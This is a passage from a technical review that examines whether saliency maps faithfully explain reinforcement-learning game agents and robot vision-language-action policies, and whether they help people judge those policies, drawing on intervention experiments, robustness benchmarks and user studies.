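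Atrey and colleagues identify three problems with the untested claims. The first is subjectivity. No saliency method defines "aiming", so two viewers who disagree about whether an agent is aiming can't settle it by measurement. The second is that some claims are unfalsifiable, such as the claim that a Seaquest agent shot a diver because it had "misunderstood" the diver as an enemy. The third is that viewers' expectations affect how they read the maps. People learn games by sorting objects into categories and guessing what causes what, so they look for the same objects and plans in a saliency map. For example, when the bright area in a racing game's map moved from the cars to the counter of cars left to pass, Yang and his co-authors wrote that the agent "celebrates in advance".

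I think the diver claim is testable but badly worded. A researcher could swap the pictures of the diver and the enemy and compare how often the agent fires at each. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recommend this kind of repair for the whole field in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They want researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that could fail.

### A template for claims that can fail

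Atrey and colleagues propose writing every claim in one form:

{these concepts} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {this representation}, resulting in {this behaviour}.

In Breakout, the claim is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel through them and moves the paddle to send the ball towards it. To test such a claim, the researcher changes the scene in a way that should leave the concept, here the tunnel, intact. There are three kinds of change.

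| Intervention | Pixels | Game state | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | change | same | same | Adding faint noise to the image |
| Semantics-preserving | change | changes | same | Mirroring the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | change | changes | changes | Moving the player to a new position |

Most saliency methods make their maps by distorting the image, for example by blurring a ball. In research on causation, a "fat-hand" intervention is one that changes more than the experimenter intended.

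Whether a change to the scene preserves the concept in a claim depends on what that concept is. Moving the lamp on the robot's desk preserves the concept "cup" but not "cup beside a lamp". If the lamp also casts a shadow on the cup, moving it is a fat-hand intervention even for a claim about the cup alone, because it also changes how the cup looks.

The researchers used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets users set the position of every object. They trained one convolutional agent per game with A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured the average saliency in a box around each object. They predicted that if an agent has learned a concept, the saliency on it should stay about the same wherever it appears.

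### The tunnel in Breakout

A gap in the wall of bricks lets the ball get behind the wall and knock out the top layers. Agents that open such a gap are a famous example of apparent planning. In the frame that Atrey and colleagues started from, the saliency map highlighted the gap.

In "Exploratory Not Explanatory", researchers shifted the bricks sideways in Breakout to test whether a tunnel through them causes high saliency. The tunnel became dimmer on the saliency map when the bricks moved left and brighter when they moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left. The original pattern didn't return, either then or when they mirrored the bricks, ball and paddle together. They concluded that saliency depends heavily on location, and that high saliency appearing after a tunnel forms doesn't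 show that the tunnel caused it.

This is good evidence against inferring from the saliency map that the agent aims at tunnels. It is weaker evidence about whether the agent does aim at them, because the study compares saliency and not where the ball goes. An agent could send the ball through tunnels on either side of the screen and still have a different map for each side. The study also presents its results as images without numbers, so it is hard to compare the differences with ordinary variation between frames.

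### The score in Amidar

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and earns points for each new segment, while five enemies patrol. The displayed score was often as salient as the player. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to guide its route, because the game is deterministic and each score corresponds to a particular stage of play.

Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways and followed the first 1,000 steps of play, averaging over 50 samples. They correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency on the score, both measured against normal play.

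| Displayed score | Hidden objects | Blurred spots | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed at one number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls by 1 to 20 every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The agent earned less reward, by varying amounts, usually because it died early. Saliency on the score hardly changed. Even the correlation of 0.274 means changes in saliency account for less than 8% of the variation in reward.

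The paper describes the hidden-object correlations as insignificant for all but one of the four alterations, but its table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of them. Neither version deserves much weight. The p-values are consistent with a calculation that treats 1,000 successive steps as independent observations, which they aren't. When an agent died early, the researchers also carried its last reward forward and set the saliency to zero. An early death therefore changes both quantities and could produce a correlation by itself.

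A more basic problem is that a faithful map would not be expected to change here. The saliency measures how much the agent's output depends on the score display, and an agent can depend as much on a wrong score as on a right one. The map suggested that the display mattered, and the agent played worse when the display was wrong, so the map and the experiment are consistent on that point.

The map couldn't show how the agent used the score, but the experiment gives a hint. Atrey and colleagues single out the two versions where the score jumped about as the ones where performance got worse. If the agent really played better with a fixed score, it probably wasn't using the score to look up its next move, since a fixed score would give it the same move all game.

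### Enemies near and far

Enemies seemed brighter in the saliency maps when they were close to the player, which suggested the third explanation, that the agent had learned to spot nearby danger. Atrey and colleagues recorded 1,000 frames and correlated each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. A negative correlation means that nearer enemies are more salient. They then moved salient enemies nearer or farther and measured the saliency again.

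| Enemy | Hidden objects, normal play | Hidden objects, enemy moved | Blurred spots, normal play | Blurred spots, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

The −0.298 for enemy 2 probably has a misplaced decimal point, because the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits a correlation of about −0.03 over 1,000 frames. That leaves one enemy out of five with a clear negative correlation in the hidden-object maps. Atrey and colleagues conclude that the pattern viewers saw wasn't there, and that this explanation fails even before the scene is changed.

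The maps made with blurred spots, which are in an appendix, don't fit that conclusion. In normal play, all five enemies were brighter when they were nearer, and the correlations were modest but real. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies, which would suggest that nearness didn't cause the brightness. Perhaps enemies tend to come close at stages of the game when the whole map is brighter.

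But the intervention is too weak to establish that. Judging by the p-values, enemy 2 had only about 115 samples, and a test that small would miss a true correlation of −0.2 more than 40% of the time. Enemy 1 had about 400 samples, and its correlation of −0.126 has the expected sign and a p-value of 0.01. For gradient maps, every entry in the intervention table is zero, including the p-values, which is impossible for data that vary. So the evidence against the third explanation is strong for one kind of map, mixed for another, and missing for gradient maps.

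### Must the same concept produce the same map?

All three tests rest on the idea that saliency should follow a concept around the screen. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, work out when this is true. Let P be an operation that rearranges the pixels of an image x, such as a shift to the right, and suppose that the network's output f never changes under it:

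f(Px) = f(x) for every x.

Differentiating both sides gives Pᵀ∇f(Px) = ∇f(x). Since P only moves pixels around, PPᵀ is the identity, and therefore

∇f(Px) = P∇f(x).

If shifting any input image leaves a network's output unchanged, the gradient map of a shifted image is the original map shifted by the same amount. A saliency method that breaks this rule for such a network is at fault. The rule need not hold for a network that treats left and right differently, because shifting the image can change its output.

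Atrey and colleagues write that learned policies "should be semantically invariant", which is a reasonable goal, but training doesn't guarantee it. Crabbé and van der Schaar point out that a convolutional network loses its invariance to shifts when it flattens its last grid of features into a list, because later layers can then give each position its own weights. The standard Atari network, which Atrey and colleagues used, is built this way. A Breakout agent also shouldn't ignore position entirely, since the paddle has to go left when the ball does.

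*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018), from the same laboratory, provides independent evidence that Amidar agents depend on such details. Witty, Lee and colleagues changed the game before play began. With one line segment already filled in, an agent collected about a tenth of its usual reward, although it started slightly closer to finishing the level. When it started at a random position or with a few segments filled in, it mostly stood still. Their agents used a different training algorithm, so these results don't prove that the A2C agents were equally brittle. But they make it likely that an Amidar agent has learned something closer to "at this point on this board, go up" than to "avoid nearby enemies".

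If a policy treats an object differently in different places, a saliency map that changes when the object moves may be faithful to the policy. The mistake would then be concluding that the policy has a general concept of tunnels or enemies. Atrey and colleagues' experiments are evidence against that conclusion, but they can't show that the maps were wrong about the policy.

A gradient map can also change a great deal between two scenes that the network handles nearly identically. Crabbé and van der Schaar followed an image classifier through training and found that its predictions stayed almost invariant while its gradients stopped moving with the image. This can happen because a small variation in the output can still have a steep gradient. To tell this case apart from a policy that depends on position, the researcher has to compare what the agent does in the two scenes.

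A saliency map that stays stable when the scene changes does not prove that the agent has learned the concept. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (2022) reports that networks with random weights can be more invariant than trained ones.

### A correct map and a wrong story

The clearest example comes from Pong, in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024). Saliency maps for deep Pong agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as a viewer would hope. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it kept playing, the agents' scores fell to the level of random play.

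Another kind of agent, whose policy is a readable decision tree, prompted this test. Its rule compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball with a short delay, so their heights have a correlation above 99%, and an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle.

Delfosse and colleagues take the result as a reason to doubt that the maps are faithful. But the maps did highlight the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it. Viewers wrongly assumed that the paddle mattered as an opponent to beat, when it mattered as a cue to the ball's position. The highlight on the ball may be misleading, but hiding the opponent can't show whether it is. Testing that would require hiding or moving the ball while leaving the opponent in place.

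Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish causal attribution, which identifies what led to the model's output, from social attribution, which is what people infer when they read the explanation as they would read a person's behaviour. An explanation can identify the causes correctly and still mislead people, and they want explanations that people will also interpret correctly.

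In CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level, some explanations have survived changes to the scene and others have not. *Understanding RL Vision* used gradient-based maps to find a feature inside an agent that seemed to detect buzzsaws, then edited the network's weights to blind the agent to that feature. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, and other failures hardly changed. When the buzzsaws themselves were invisible, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The explanation was therefore right but incomplete, since the agent had other ways of detecting buzzsaws.

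The same maps showed coins raising the agent's estimate of success. This does not show that the agent was trying to reach the coin, because a coin can raise the estimate without guiding the agent's moves. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a slightly different version of CoinRun and then put the coin in random places. The agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

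### How far the result extends

Atrey and colleagues tested two games and one training algorithm, and describe their choice of model as arbitrary because they were proposing a method. They chose which explanations to test by watching for atypical, interesting or popular behaviour. They found problems with all three explanations, which is a reason for caution, but their results can't be used to estimate how many of the 46 published claims are false.

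Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, come closest to a larger version of the test, although they measured scores, not maps. They altered 17 Atari games, mostly to make them easier, for example by stopping all the cars on a road the player has to cross. Every type of agent they tested did worse overall. Of the 15 games that people also played, human scores rose on 13, while the deep agents usually did much worse. Even IMPALA, the most robust deep agent, lost more than half its performance on ten.

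Blüml and colleagues infer that the agents had learned shortcuts. Some of the losses may instead come from unfamiliar images, since even an easier game can look different from the images the network was trained on. Either way, the results suggest that position-dependent and scene-dependent policies are common among Atari agents, not only in Amidar. They are also consistent with Atrey and colleagues' view that only changing the game can expose such a policy.

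### The template applied to the cup and the lamp

Robot researchers have begun to make similar checks. Shi and colleagues, for example, hid objects during whole runs. Suppose the map for the cup robot is bright on the cup. At least three explanations fit this map. The optimistic one is that the policy has learned to locate the cup from its image, and so will grasp it wherever it stands. But the policy may instead work out where to reach from the lamp's position, and the cup may be bright for some minor reason, such as the timing of the grip. Or the policy may recognise the desk and repeat its usual movement.

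The table gives the shift in the grasp that each claim predicts if an engineer moves things 10 centimetres to the right.

| What moves | Finds the cup | Measures from the lamp | Repeats the usual movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup only | 10 cm | 0 cm | 0 cm |
| Lamp only | 0 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
| Cup and lamp together | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |

Moving everything together, like mirroring the whole Breakout screen, can't distinguish the first two claims. The engineer should also move each object in several directions, because a policy may locate the cup on the left half of the desk but repeat a habitual motion when the cup is on the right. None of the predictions involves saliency. The map helped the engineer choose which objects to move, and an engineer who saw the lamp highlighted on it would have thought of the second row sooner.

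The instruction's effect should be tested too, because the policy may grasp the cup without using the word "cup". *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that the VLAs it tested still performed well on LIBERO with the instruction removed. When the instruction named a different object from the one in the training task, the robots' grasps spread around both objects. On one set of such tasks, π0 scored 70.9% for following the new instruction, π0.5 scored 39.3% and OpenVLA scored 6.8%. An engineer could leave the desk unchanged, ask for the lamp, and see whether the gripper still goes to the cup.

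## Do the maps expose reliance on irrelevant features?

An irrelevant cue can come from the setting of the demonstrations, like the lamp beside the cup. It can also come from the demonstrator's own actions, which leave traces in the images that follow. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on recordings that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, although the light is only an effect of braking.

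Suppose the recording lasts one minute at ten frames a second, and the driver brakes once, for three seconds. A policy that brakes whenever the light is on matches the driver in 598 of the 600 frames, missing only the first frame of braking and the first frame after it ends. On the road, the same policy never brakes, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The score display in Amidar also reflected earlier moves.

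### More information, worse driving

To produce this effect deliberately, de Haan and colleagues gave policies the expert's previous action as an extra input. The action was an additional number in two simple control tasks, MountainCar and Hopper, and a digit drawn on the screen in Pong and two other Atari games. For comparison, other policies received random noise in place of the number, or a screen without the digit.

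All the policies predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on held-out demonstrations. But those that could use the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the controls or never matched them. In Pong, the policy with the digit predicted the expert better than the control policy but scored lower when it played.

De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from a driving simulator. A network that received the car's past positions predicted the demonstrations better than one that didn't. It also had about twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though both figures varied widely.

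Statistics on the recordings can't easily identify the misleading input. In MountainCar, that input was the previous action, which shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's next action. The two inputs that influenced the expert shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits, so the misleading input looked more useful than one of them.

Their remedy is to try out policies that use different inputs. They train a single network on randomly masked inputs,

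π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G),

where X is the list of inputs and G has a 1 for each input the policy may use and a 0 for each one it may not. With n inputs, this gives 2ⁿ policies in one network. The method then picks a G, runs that policy for an episode and records the total reward. It fits a linear model that predicts the reward from G, and uses the model to choose which policies to try next. If runs go worse when the policy can use the previous action, that input gets a negative weight, and the final policy ignores it. In MountainCar and Hopper, the method found the true causes within tens of episodes. In another version, an expert supplies the right action for situations where the candidate policies disagree most.

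Masking single pixels would be useless in the Atari games, so the researchers first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers that tend to represent separate features. On Pong and one other game, the policy trained with the remedy then matched one that had never seen the digit. When the researchers redrew Pong frames with random values for the numbers the method had rejected, the digit changed but the ball and paddles stayed in place.

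This works because the policy's own actions break the link between the cue and the correct action. The cup robot's actions don't separate the lamp from the cup, so the method could not rule out the lamp until someone moved the lamp or the cup.

### The Nuisance Mass Ratio

A saliency map can expose a cue like the digit, which is small, visible and always in the same place. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a score for a whole policy. They divide each image into the robot itself, the objects and surfaces needed for the task, and nuisance regions such as walls, reflections and distracting objects. The Nuisance Mass Ratio (NMR) is

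NMR@k = average over images of |H_k ∩ N| / |H_k|,

where H_k is the set of most important patches according to ISS, their random-mask method, and N is the set of nuisance patches. A value of 0 means that none of the most important patches lies in a nuisance region, and a value of 1 means that all of them do.

The paper defines H_k inconsistently. In the formal definition, H_k is the set of highest-ranked patches that together hold k% of the total score. In one appendix, it is the set of highest-scoring pixels, apparently the top k% by number. Another appendix doesn't use H_k and divides the score in nuisance regions by the score of the whole image. These differences matter, as an invented map of 100 patches shows.

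| Part of the image | Patches | Score per patch | Nuisance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper | 1 | 6 | no |
| Cup | 1 | 4 | no |
| Lamp | 4 | 3 | yes |
| Arm | 4 | 1.5 | no |
| Wall | 60 | 0.8 | yes |
| Table | 30 | 0.8 | no |

The scores add up to 100. With k = 10, the formal definition selects only the gripper and the cup, so the NMR is 0. Using the ten highest-scoring patches instead includes the four lamp patches and gives 0.4. Using the whole image gives 0.6. A random ranking would score 0.64 on average, because 64 of the 100 patches are nuisance, so an NMR is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the image is nuisance.

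### A correlation of −0.77

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 18 simulated tasks, then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones. They ran each of the 41 tasks 25 times with each of five random seeds. The correlation between success rate and NMR was −0.77 at k = 10, so NMR accounts for about 59% of the variance in success rate.

They tried five values of k and highlighted the one with the strongest correlation. This probably inflates the figure only a little, since they describe the correlations at other values as slightly weaker. The count of 205 data points is more misleading. The seeds add little information, since 13 of the 18 familiar tasks had exactly the same success rate with all five. If we treat the 41 tasks as the sample instead, a 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.61 to −0.87.

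The correlation also pools familiar and new tasks, which have average success rates of 59% and 24%. Going by the success rates in the paper, a score that only labeled each task as familiar or new would have a correlation of about −0.49 with success. The NMR must therefore also correlate with success within at least one group, but the difference between the groups may account for a good part of the −0.77.

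That difference may not come from reliance on the wall. Blurring random parts of the image produced a squared change in the action about six times as large on new tasks as on familiar ones. If an unfamiliar scene makes the policy react to blur anywhere, the scores spread over the whole image and the NMR rises towards the nuisance share. A high NMR would still be a useful warning, but repainting the wall might change nothing. Researchers could test this by changing only the nuisance regions and checking whether success falls most on the tasks with a high NMR.

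Some tasks may also fail for reasons unrelated to the background. π0.5 never put a ring on a peg or a shape into a sorter, although it had trained on both tasks, and both need precise movements. Only one policy was tested, so it's unclear whether the same NMR would predict the same success rate for another policy.

The score also depends on what someone decides is irrelevant. In the simulations, the software supplies exact outlines, but a person still has to assign each object to a region. Zhang and colleagues count table surfaces as necessary for the task, so a policy that located the cup by a scratch on the table would get a perfect score. They count shadows as a nuisance, although the gripper's shadow can help a policy judge the gripper's height.

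### Attention in failed runs

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, looked for the same pattern in attention maps, comparing successful and failed runs of three VLAs. They counted a patch as important if the words of the instruction attended to it strongly. For SpatialVLA, one of the three, this selected 109 of the 256 patches. In all three policies, the action tokens' total attention to the other patches was higher in failed runs (p < 0.001), especially halfway through, when the robot begins to grasp and move the object.

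The network's own attention thus determines which patches count as unimportant. If the word "cup" attends to a bowl, attention to the real cup may count as a distraction. Attention could also shift to unimportant patches because the run is already failing and the images have become unfamiliar. Hard tasks may have both more clutter and more failures.

Interventions can help distinguish causes from correlations. Li and colleagues removed unimportant patches that received more attention than a threshold. They set this threshold separately for each policy, relative to the highest attention inside the important region. For comparison, they removed unimportant patches at random. The table gives success rates in percent on four tasks with one robot.

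| Policy | Nothing removed | High-attention patches removed | Random patches removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpatialVLA | 29.2 | 37.5 | 17.7 |
| Nora | 6.2 | 11.5 | 5.2 |
| UniVLA | 68.7 | 74.0 | 62.5 |

The success rates are consistent with 24 runs per task, or 96 per policy. If so, the three policies gained eight, five and five successes, and chance could easily explain any one of these gains. Chance is less likely to explain all three, and Nora also improved on all four sets of LIBERO tasks, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. SpatialVLA's gap of 19 successes between the two kinds of removal is too large to be luck. Removing random patches made all three policies worse, so the supposedly unimportant region probably contained something they needed.

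Misplaced attention therefore probably causes some failures, which fits the success of BYOVLA's edits to irrelevant regions. It can't be the main cause in these tests, because SpatialVLA still failed in 60 of its 96 runs after the removal. The difference between successful and failed runs doesn't show how many of those failures began with a distraction. It would help to know whether attention shifts before or after the first wrong movement.

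### A clean map over a flawed policy

An engineer who sees a map that highlights only the cup and gripper may conclude that the policy doesn't rely on irrelevant features. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this inference on image classifiers with known flaws. For example, they pasted a hospital tag onto every hand X-ray from one age group and trained a network on these images. They called a network flawed if adding the tag to other X-rays made it predict that age group more than 85% of the time. Other networks learned to rely on a stripe or a blurred background. They then made maps with plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

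When the X-ray contained the tag, the flawed network's maps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. With the blurred background, no method was reliable, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

The maps also gave false positives. On photographs of dogs with a tag added, maps from networks that did not rely on the tag had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.81 to the ideal map for a network that did. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the network used it.

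When the image has no tag, the map can't highlight one. The braking policy has the same problem, because its dashboard light is off in most frames. Blurring the unlit light doesn't change the policy's output, so the map for the moment a pedestrian steps into the road doesn't reveal the flaw. The engineer would have to examine a frame in which the light was on, and would have little reason to choose one without already suspecting the flaw.

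Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. But on X-rays without the tag, maps from flawed and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four methods, which is weak on their own scale. It's unclear whether the flaw caused the difference, because maps from two sound networks trained from different starting weights might differ just as much.

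For each of three cues, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, trained 100 flawed and 100 sound networks on images of simple shapes. They trained another network to tell whether a single heat map came from a flawed network, and tested it on maps from networks not used in its training. It was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing. For images from the affected class without the cue, it was right 84% to 90% of the time.

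The maps thus contained information about the flaw, often in a form that people couldn't see. But the method is hard to apply to a robot, because someone has to know the flaw already and train many policies that have it. A detector trained on policies that rely on lamps may not recognise one that relies on a scratch.

### Cues with no region to highlight

A saliency map gives each region a score, so it works best for cues that occupy one region, unlike lighting, which affects the whole image. Suppose a policy shifts its gripper by 10 centimetres times the average brightness of 256 patches, where brightness runs from 0 to 1. If the room dims from 0.6 to 0.4, the gripper moves 2 centimetres. Painting one patch black moves it by only 0.02 centimetres, and blurring a patch hardly moves it because the patch's average brightness barely changes. If hiding the cup's patch moves the gripper by half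 a centimetre, that patch will score more than 20 times as high as any other, even though dimming the room moves the gripper four times as far.

Evidence of the camera's viewpoint is also spread over the image, since a policy can infer it from the edges of the table, the angle of the arm or the position of most objects. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, it carried out the first. It had learned to choose the task by the viewpoint and ignore the words. A map of that run might still look sensible, highlighting the gripper and the object it was reaching for.

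Large robot datasets encourage such shortcuts because they combine many smaller collections, each with its own cameras, rooms and tasks. Xing and colleagues model two collections that have no viewpoints and no tasks in common. The normalised mutual information between viewpoint and task, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if each determines the other, is then

I = 4 / (C + 4),

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and of tasks within each collection, in bits. With a single viewpoint and a single task in each, C = 0 and I = 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, C = 8 and I = 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals which collection an image comes from, and so which four tasks are possible. To remove the shortcut altogether, the collections have to share viewpoints or tasks.

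A saliency map of the camera image can't show whether a policy relies on the robot's joint positions, because they are a separate input. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) reports that policies rely on these positions so heavily that they overfit to the paths in the demonstrations. As with the brake light, removing the information improved behaviour. When policies used only camera images, average success rose from 0% to 85% in tests with changed heights, and from 6% to 64% in tests with changed horizontal positions.

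### Tests that need no map

Robustness tests change the scene and count failures. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses seven kinds of change to create 10,030 variants of the LIBERO tasks. The table gives success rates in percent for three of the ten policies in its main comparison.

| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
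| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT lost less than 5 points when the background textures changed and 60 when the arm started in a different pose. The small loss from new backgrounds fits the small effect of Shi and colleagues' background mosaic. An engineer who measured only how much importance the maps assigned to the background could easily approve OpenVLA-OFT and miss its worst weakness, which is its sensitivity to the arm's starting pose.

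Fei and colleagues also found that adding unfamiliar objects to the scene hardly affected π0 and four other policies, but moving the target object lowered their success substantially. They infer that the policies had partly memorised where objects stand. Such a policy's saliency map could look clean, because the policy ignores distractions and may still respond to the target in its usual place.

A failure under one of these changes doesn't always mean that the policy relied on something irrelevant. The camera's position affects how an image should be converted into a movement, and some variants move the camera to twice its original distance or swing it far around the scene. Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, but the larger ones don't seem modest. When they trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied runs, its success rate with changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to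 92.8%. Much of the original failure therefore came from a lack of variety in the training data. Success with changed starting poses rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

Policies from 2026 still handle some changes much better than others. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with changed starting poses and 94.1% with changed backgrounds, but only 60.9% with changed viewpoints and 58.4% with changed layouts. The policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranks fourth of fourteen overall, yet its success rate falls to 9.8% when the camera moves. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 94% success for backgrounds and 61% for starting poses, but notes that the categories differ in difficulty, so such comparisons don't establish what causes the failures.

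Maps and robustness tests therefore miss different things.

| What the policy relies on | Saliency map | LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| A lamp beside the cup | Can highlight the lamp | Fails when the cup moves, without identifying the lamp |
| The cup's usual position | May highlight only the cup | Fails when the cup moves |
| Lighting or camera viewpoint | Has no single region to highlight | Fails when either changes |
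| Joint positions | Can't show them | Fails when the starting pose changes |
| An object that no variant alters | Can highlight the object | May show no loss |

Robustness tests are the better place to start because they measure what the robot does and can detect cues that do not correspond to any region of the image. But they cover only the changes that someone thought to test, and a drop in success seldom shows which cue the policy relied on. A saliency map may then suggest what to test next, but if the robot fails when the cup is moved, a map that highlights nothing suspicious does not make that failure less real.

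## Do these pictures help people judge a policy?

Even a faithful picture is useful only if the person looking at it draws the right conclusion. Studies have tested whether pictures help people find a flaw, predict the next action, choose the better policy, or feel confident. Pictures that helped with one of these did not reliably help with the others, and nearly all the viewers were judging game agents.

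### Finding a planted flaw

The agents that Greydanus and colleagues trained to copy an expert's moves from hint pixels make a convenient test because the researchers knew what was wrong with them. Thirty-one students watched videos of one of these agents and a control agent without usable hints playing Breakout, then answered questions. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps and answered again.

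| Which agent has the more robust strategy? | Video alone | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Flawed agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

That is a net gain of seven people. Chance could produce it if many students switched in each direction, and the published percentages don't show how many did. No group watched the plain videos twice, so a second look may also have helped. But the students generally wrote that they changed their answer after seeing the flawed agent attend to "the green dots", which suggests the maps helped. With the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as that agent's main source of information, but only 18 judged the control agent more robust. At least three students therefore recognized what the flawed agent relied on without concluding that its strategy was weaker.

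Olson and colleagues ran a larger test with counterfactual images. They compared a normal Space Invaders agent with a flawed one that couldn't see its own ship but scored about as well. Sixty people with no expertise in machine learning played the game for five minutes, watched a video of each agent and guessed which one had a malfunctioning sensor. They then studied ten examples per agent and guessed again. Each example showed the original frame, a changed frame in which the agent would supposedly move differently, and the difference between the two.

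Half the participants saw changed frames produced by a generator. For the other half, the researchers searched 25 million recorded frames for one that the agent represented similarly to the original but in which it chose a different move.

| Answer | Generated frames: before | after | Recorded frames: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct agent | 17 | 27 | 19 | 14 |
| Wrong agent | 10 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
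| Can't tell | 3 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Also named the object it couldn't see | 0 | 18 | 0 | 5 |

The generated frames clearly helped. The decline with recorded frames may be due to chance (p = 0.14), although one passage of the paper describes that group as significantly improved. Someone who guessed both the agent and the object would be right one time in eight, so five correct diagnoses out of 30 is close to guessing. The recorded frames were perfectly realistic, but they often differed from the original in many ways at once. In one, the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

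The generated frames helped viewers find the flaw, although the validity test by Huber and colleagues suggests that most of these frames weren't counterfactuals. Viewers could find the flaw because the ship never moved in the flawed agent's images. Olson and colleagues had also increased a generator setting for that agent to make the changes more visible. A high score on this task therefore doesn't show that each picture faithfully explained a move.

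### Why a planted flaw is an easy case

The hint pixels and the ship each occupy one visible place, so the viewer only has to notice that one object lights up, or that it never changes while the others do. Huber and colleagues make this point about the blind agent, and argue that understanding a strategy also requires seeing how an object has to change. Neither study included a flaw that can't be tied to one place in the image, such as reliance on the lighting.

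Olson and colleagues also told participants that one of the two agents was faulty and gave them four objects to choose from. Before asking again, the software charted each participant's own answers about which objects each agent attended to, which made a neglected object easy to spot. An engineer approving the cup robot has only one policy, has no list of possible faults, and doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

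False alarms matter a lot in that situation. Suppose 10 of 100 policies rely on the lamp, and engineers with saliency maps reject nine of those but also 20% of the 90 sound ones. They reject 27 policies, 18 of them sound. A study in which one of two agents is always faulty can't estimate that false-alarm rate.

The choice of flaw also favoured the pictures. Olson and colleagues had tried hiding half the screen, but the agent then played only in the half it could see. An agent that couldn't see bullets spent most of the game under the barriers. People could spot both problems without an explanation, so the researchers chose a subtler flaw. That was reasonable for an experiment, but the result can't be used to estimate how much pictures help with flaws in general. Even the subtle flaw was partly visible in the videos. Of the 55 people who picked an agent before seeing any explanation, 36 picked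 the right one, which would seldom happen by guessing.

### Predicting the next action

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge et al., 2019) directly tested whether people could predict an agent's moves. The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent attacks one of four quadrants at each of 14 decision points. They split 124 participants with no training in AI into four groups. One group saw only the game, one also saw saliency maps, one saw the game with reward bars, and one saw the game with both. The reward bars show the agent's estimate of each type of reward from a move, such as points for destroying an enemy fort. To make the maps, the researchers changed one property of an object at a time, for example turning a friend into an enemy, and measured how the expected rewards changed.

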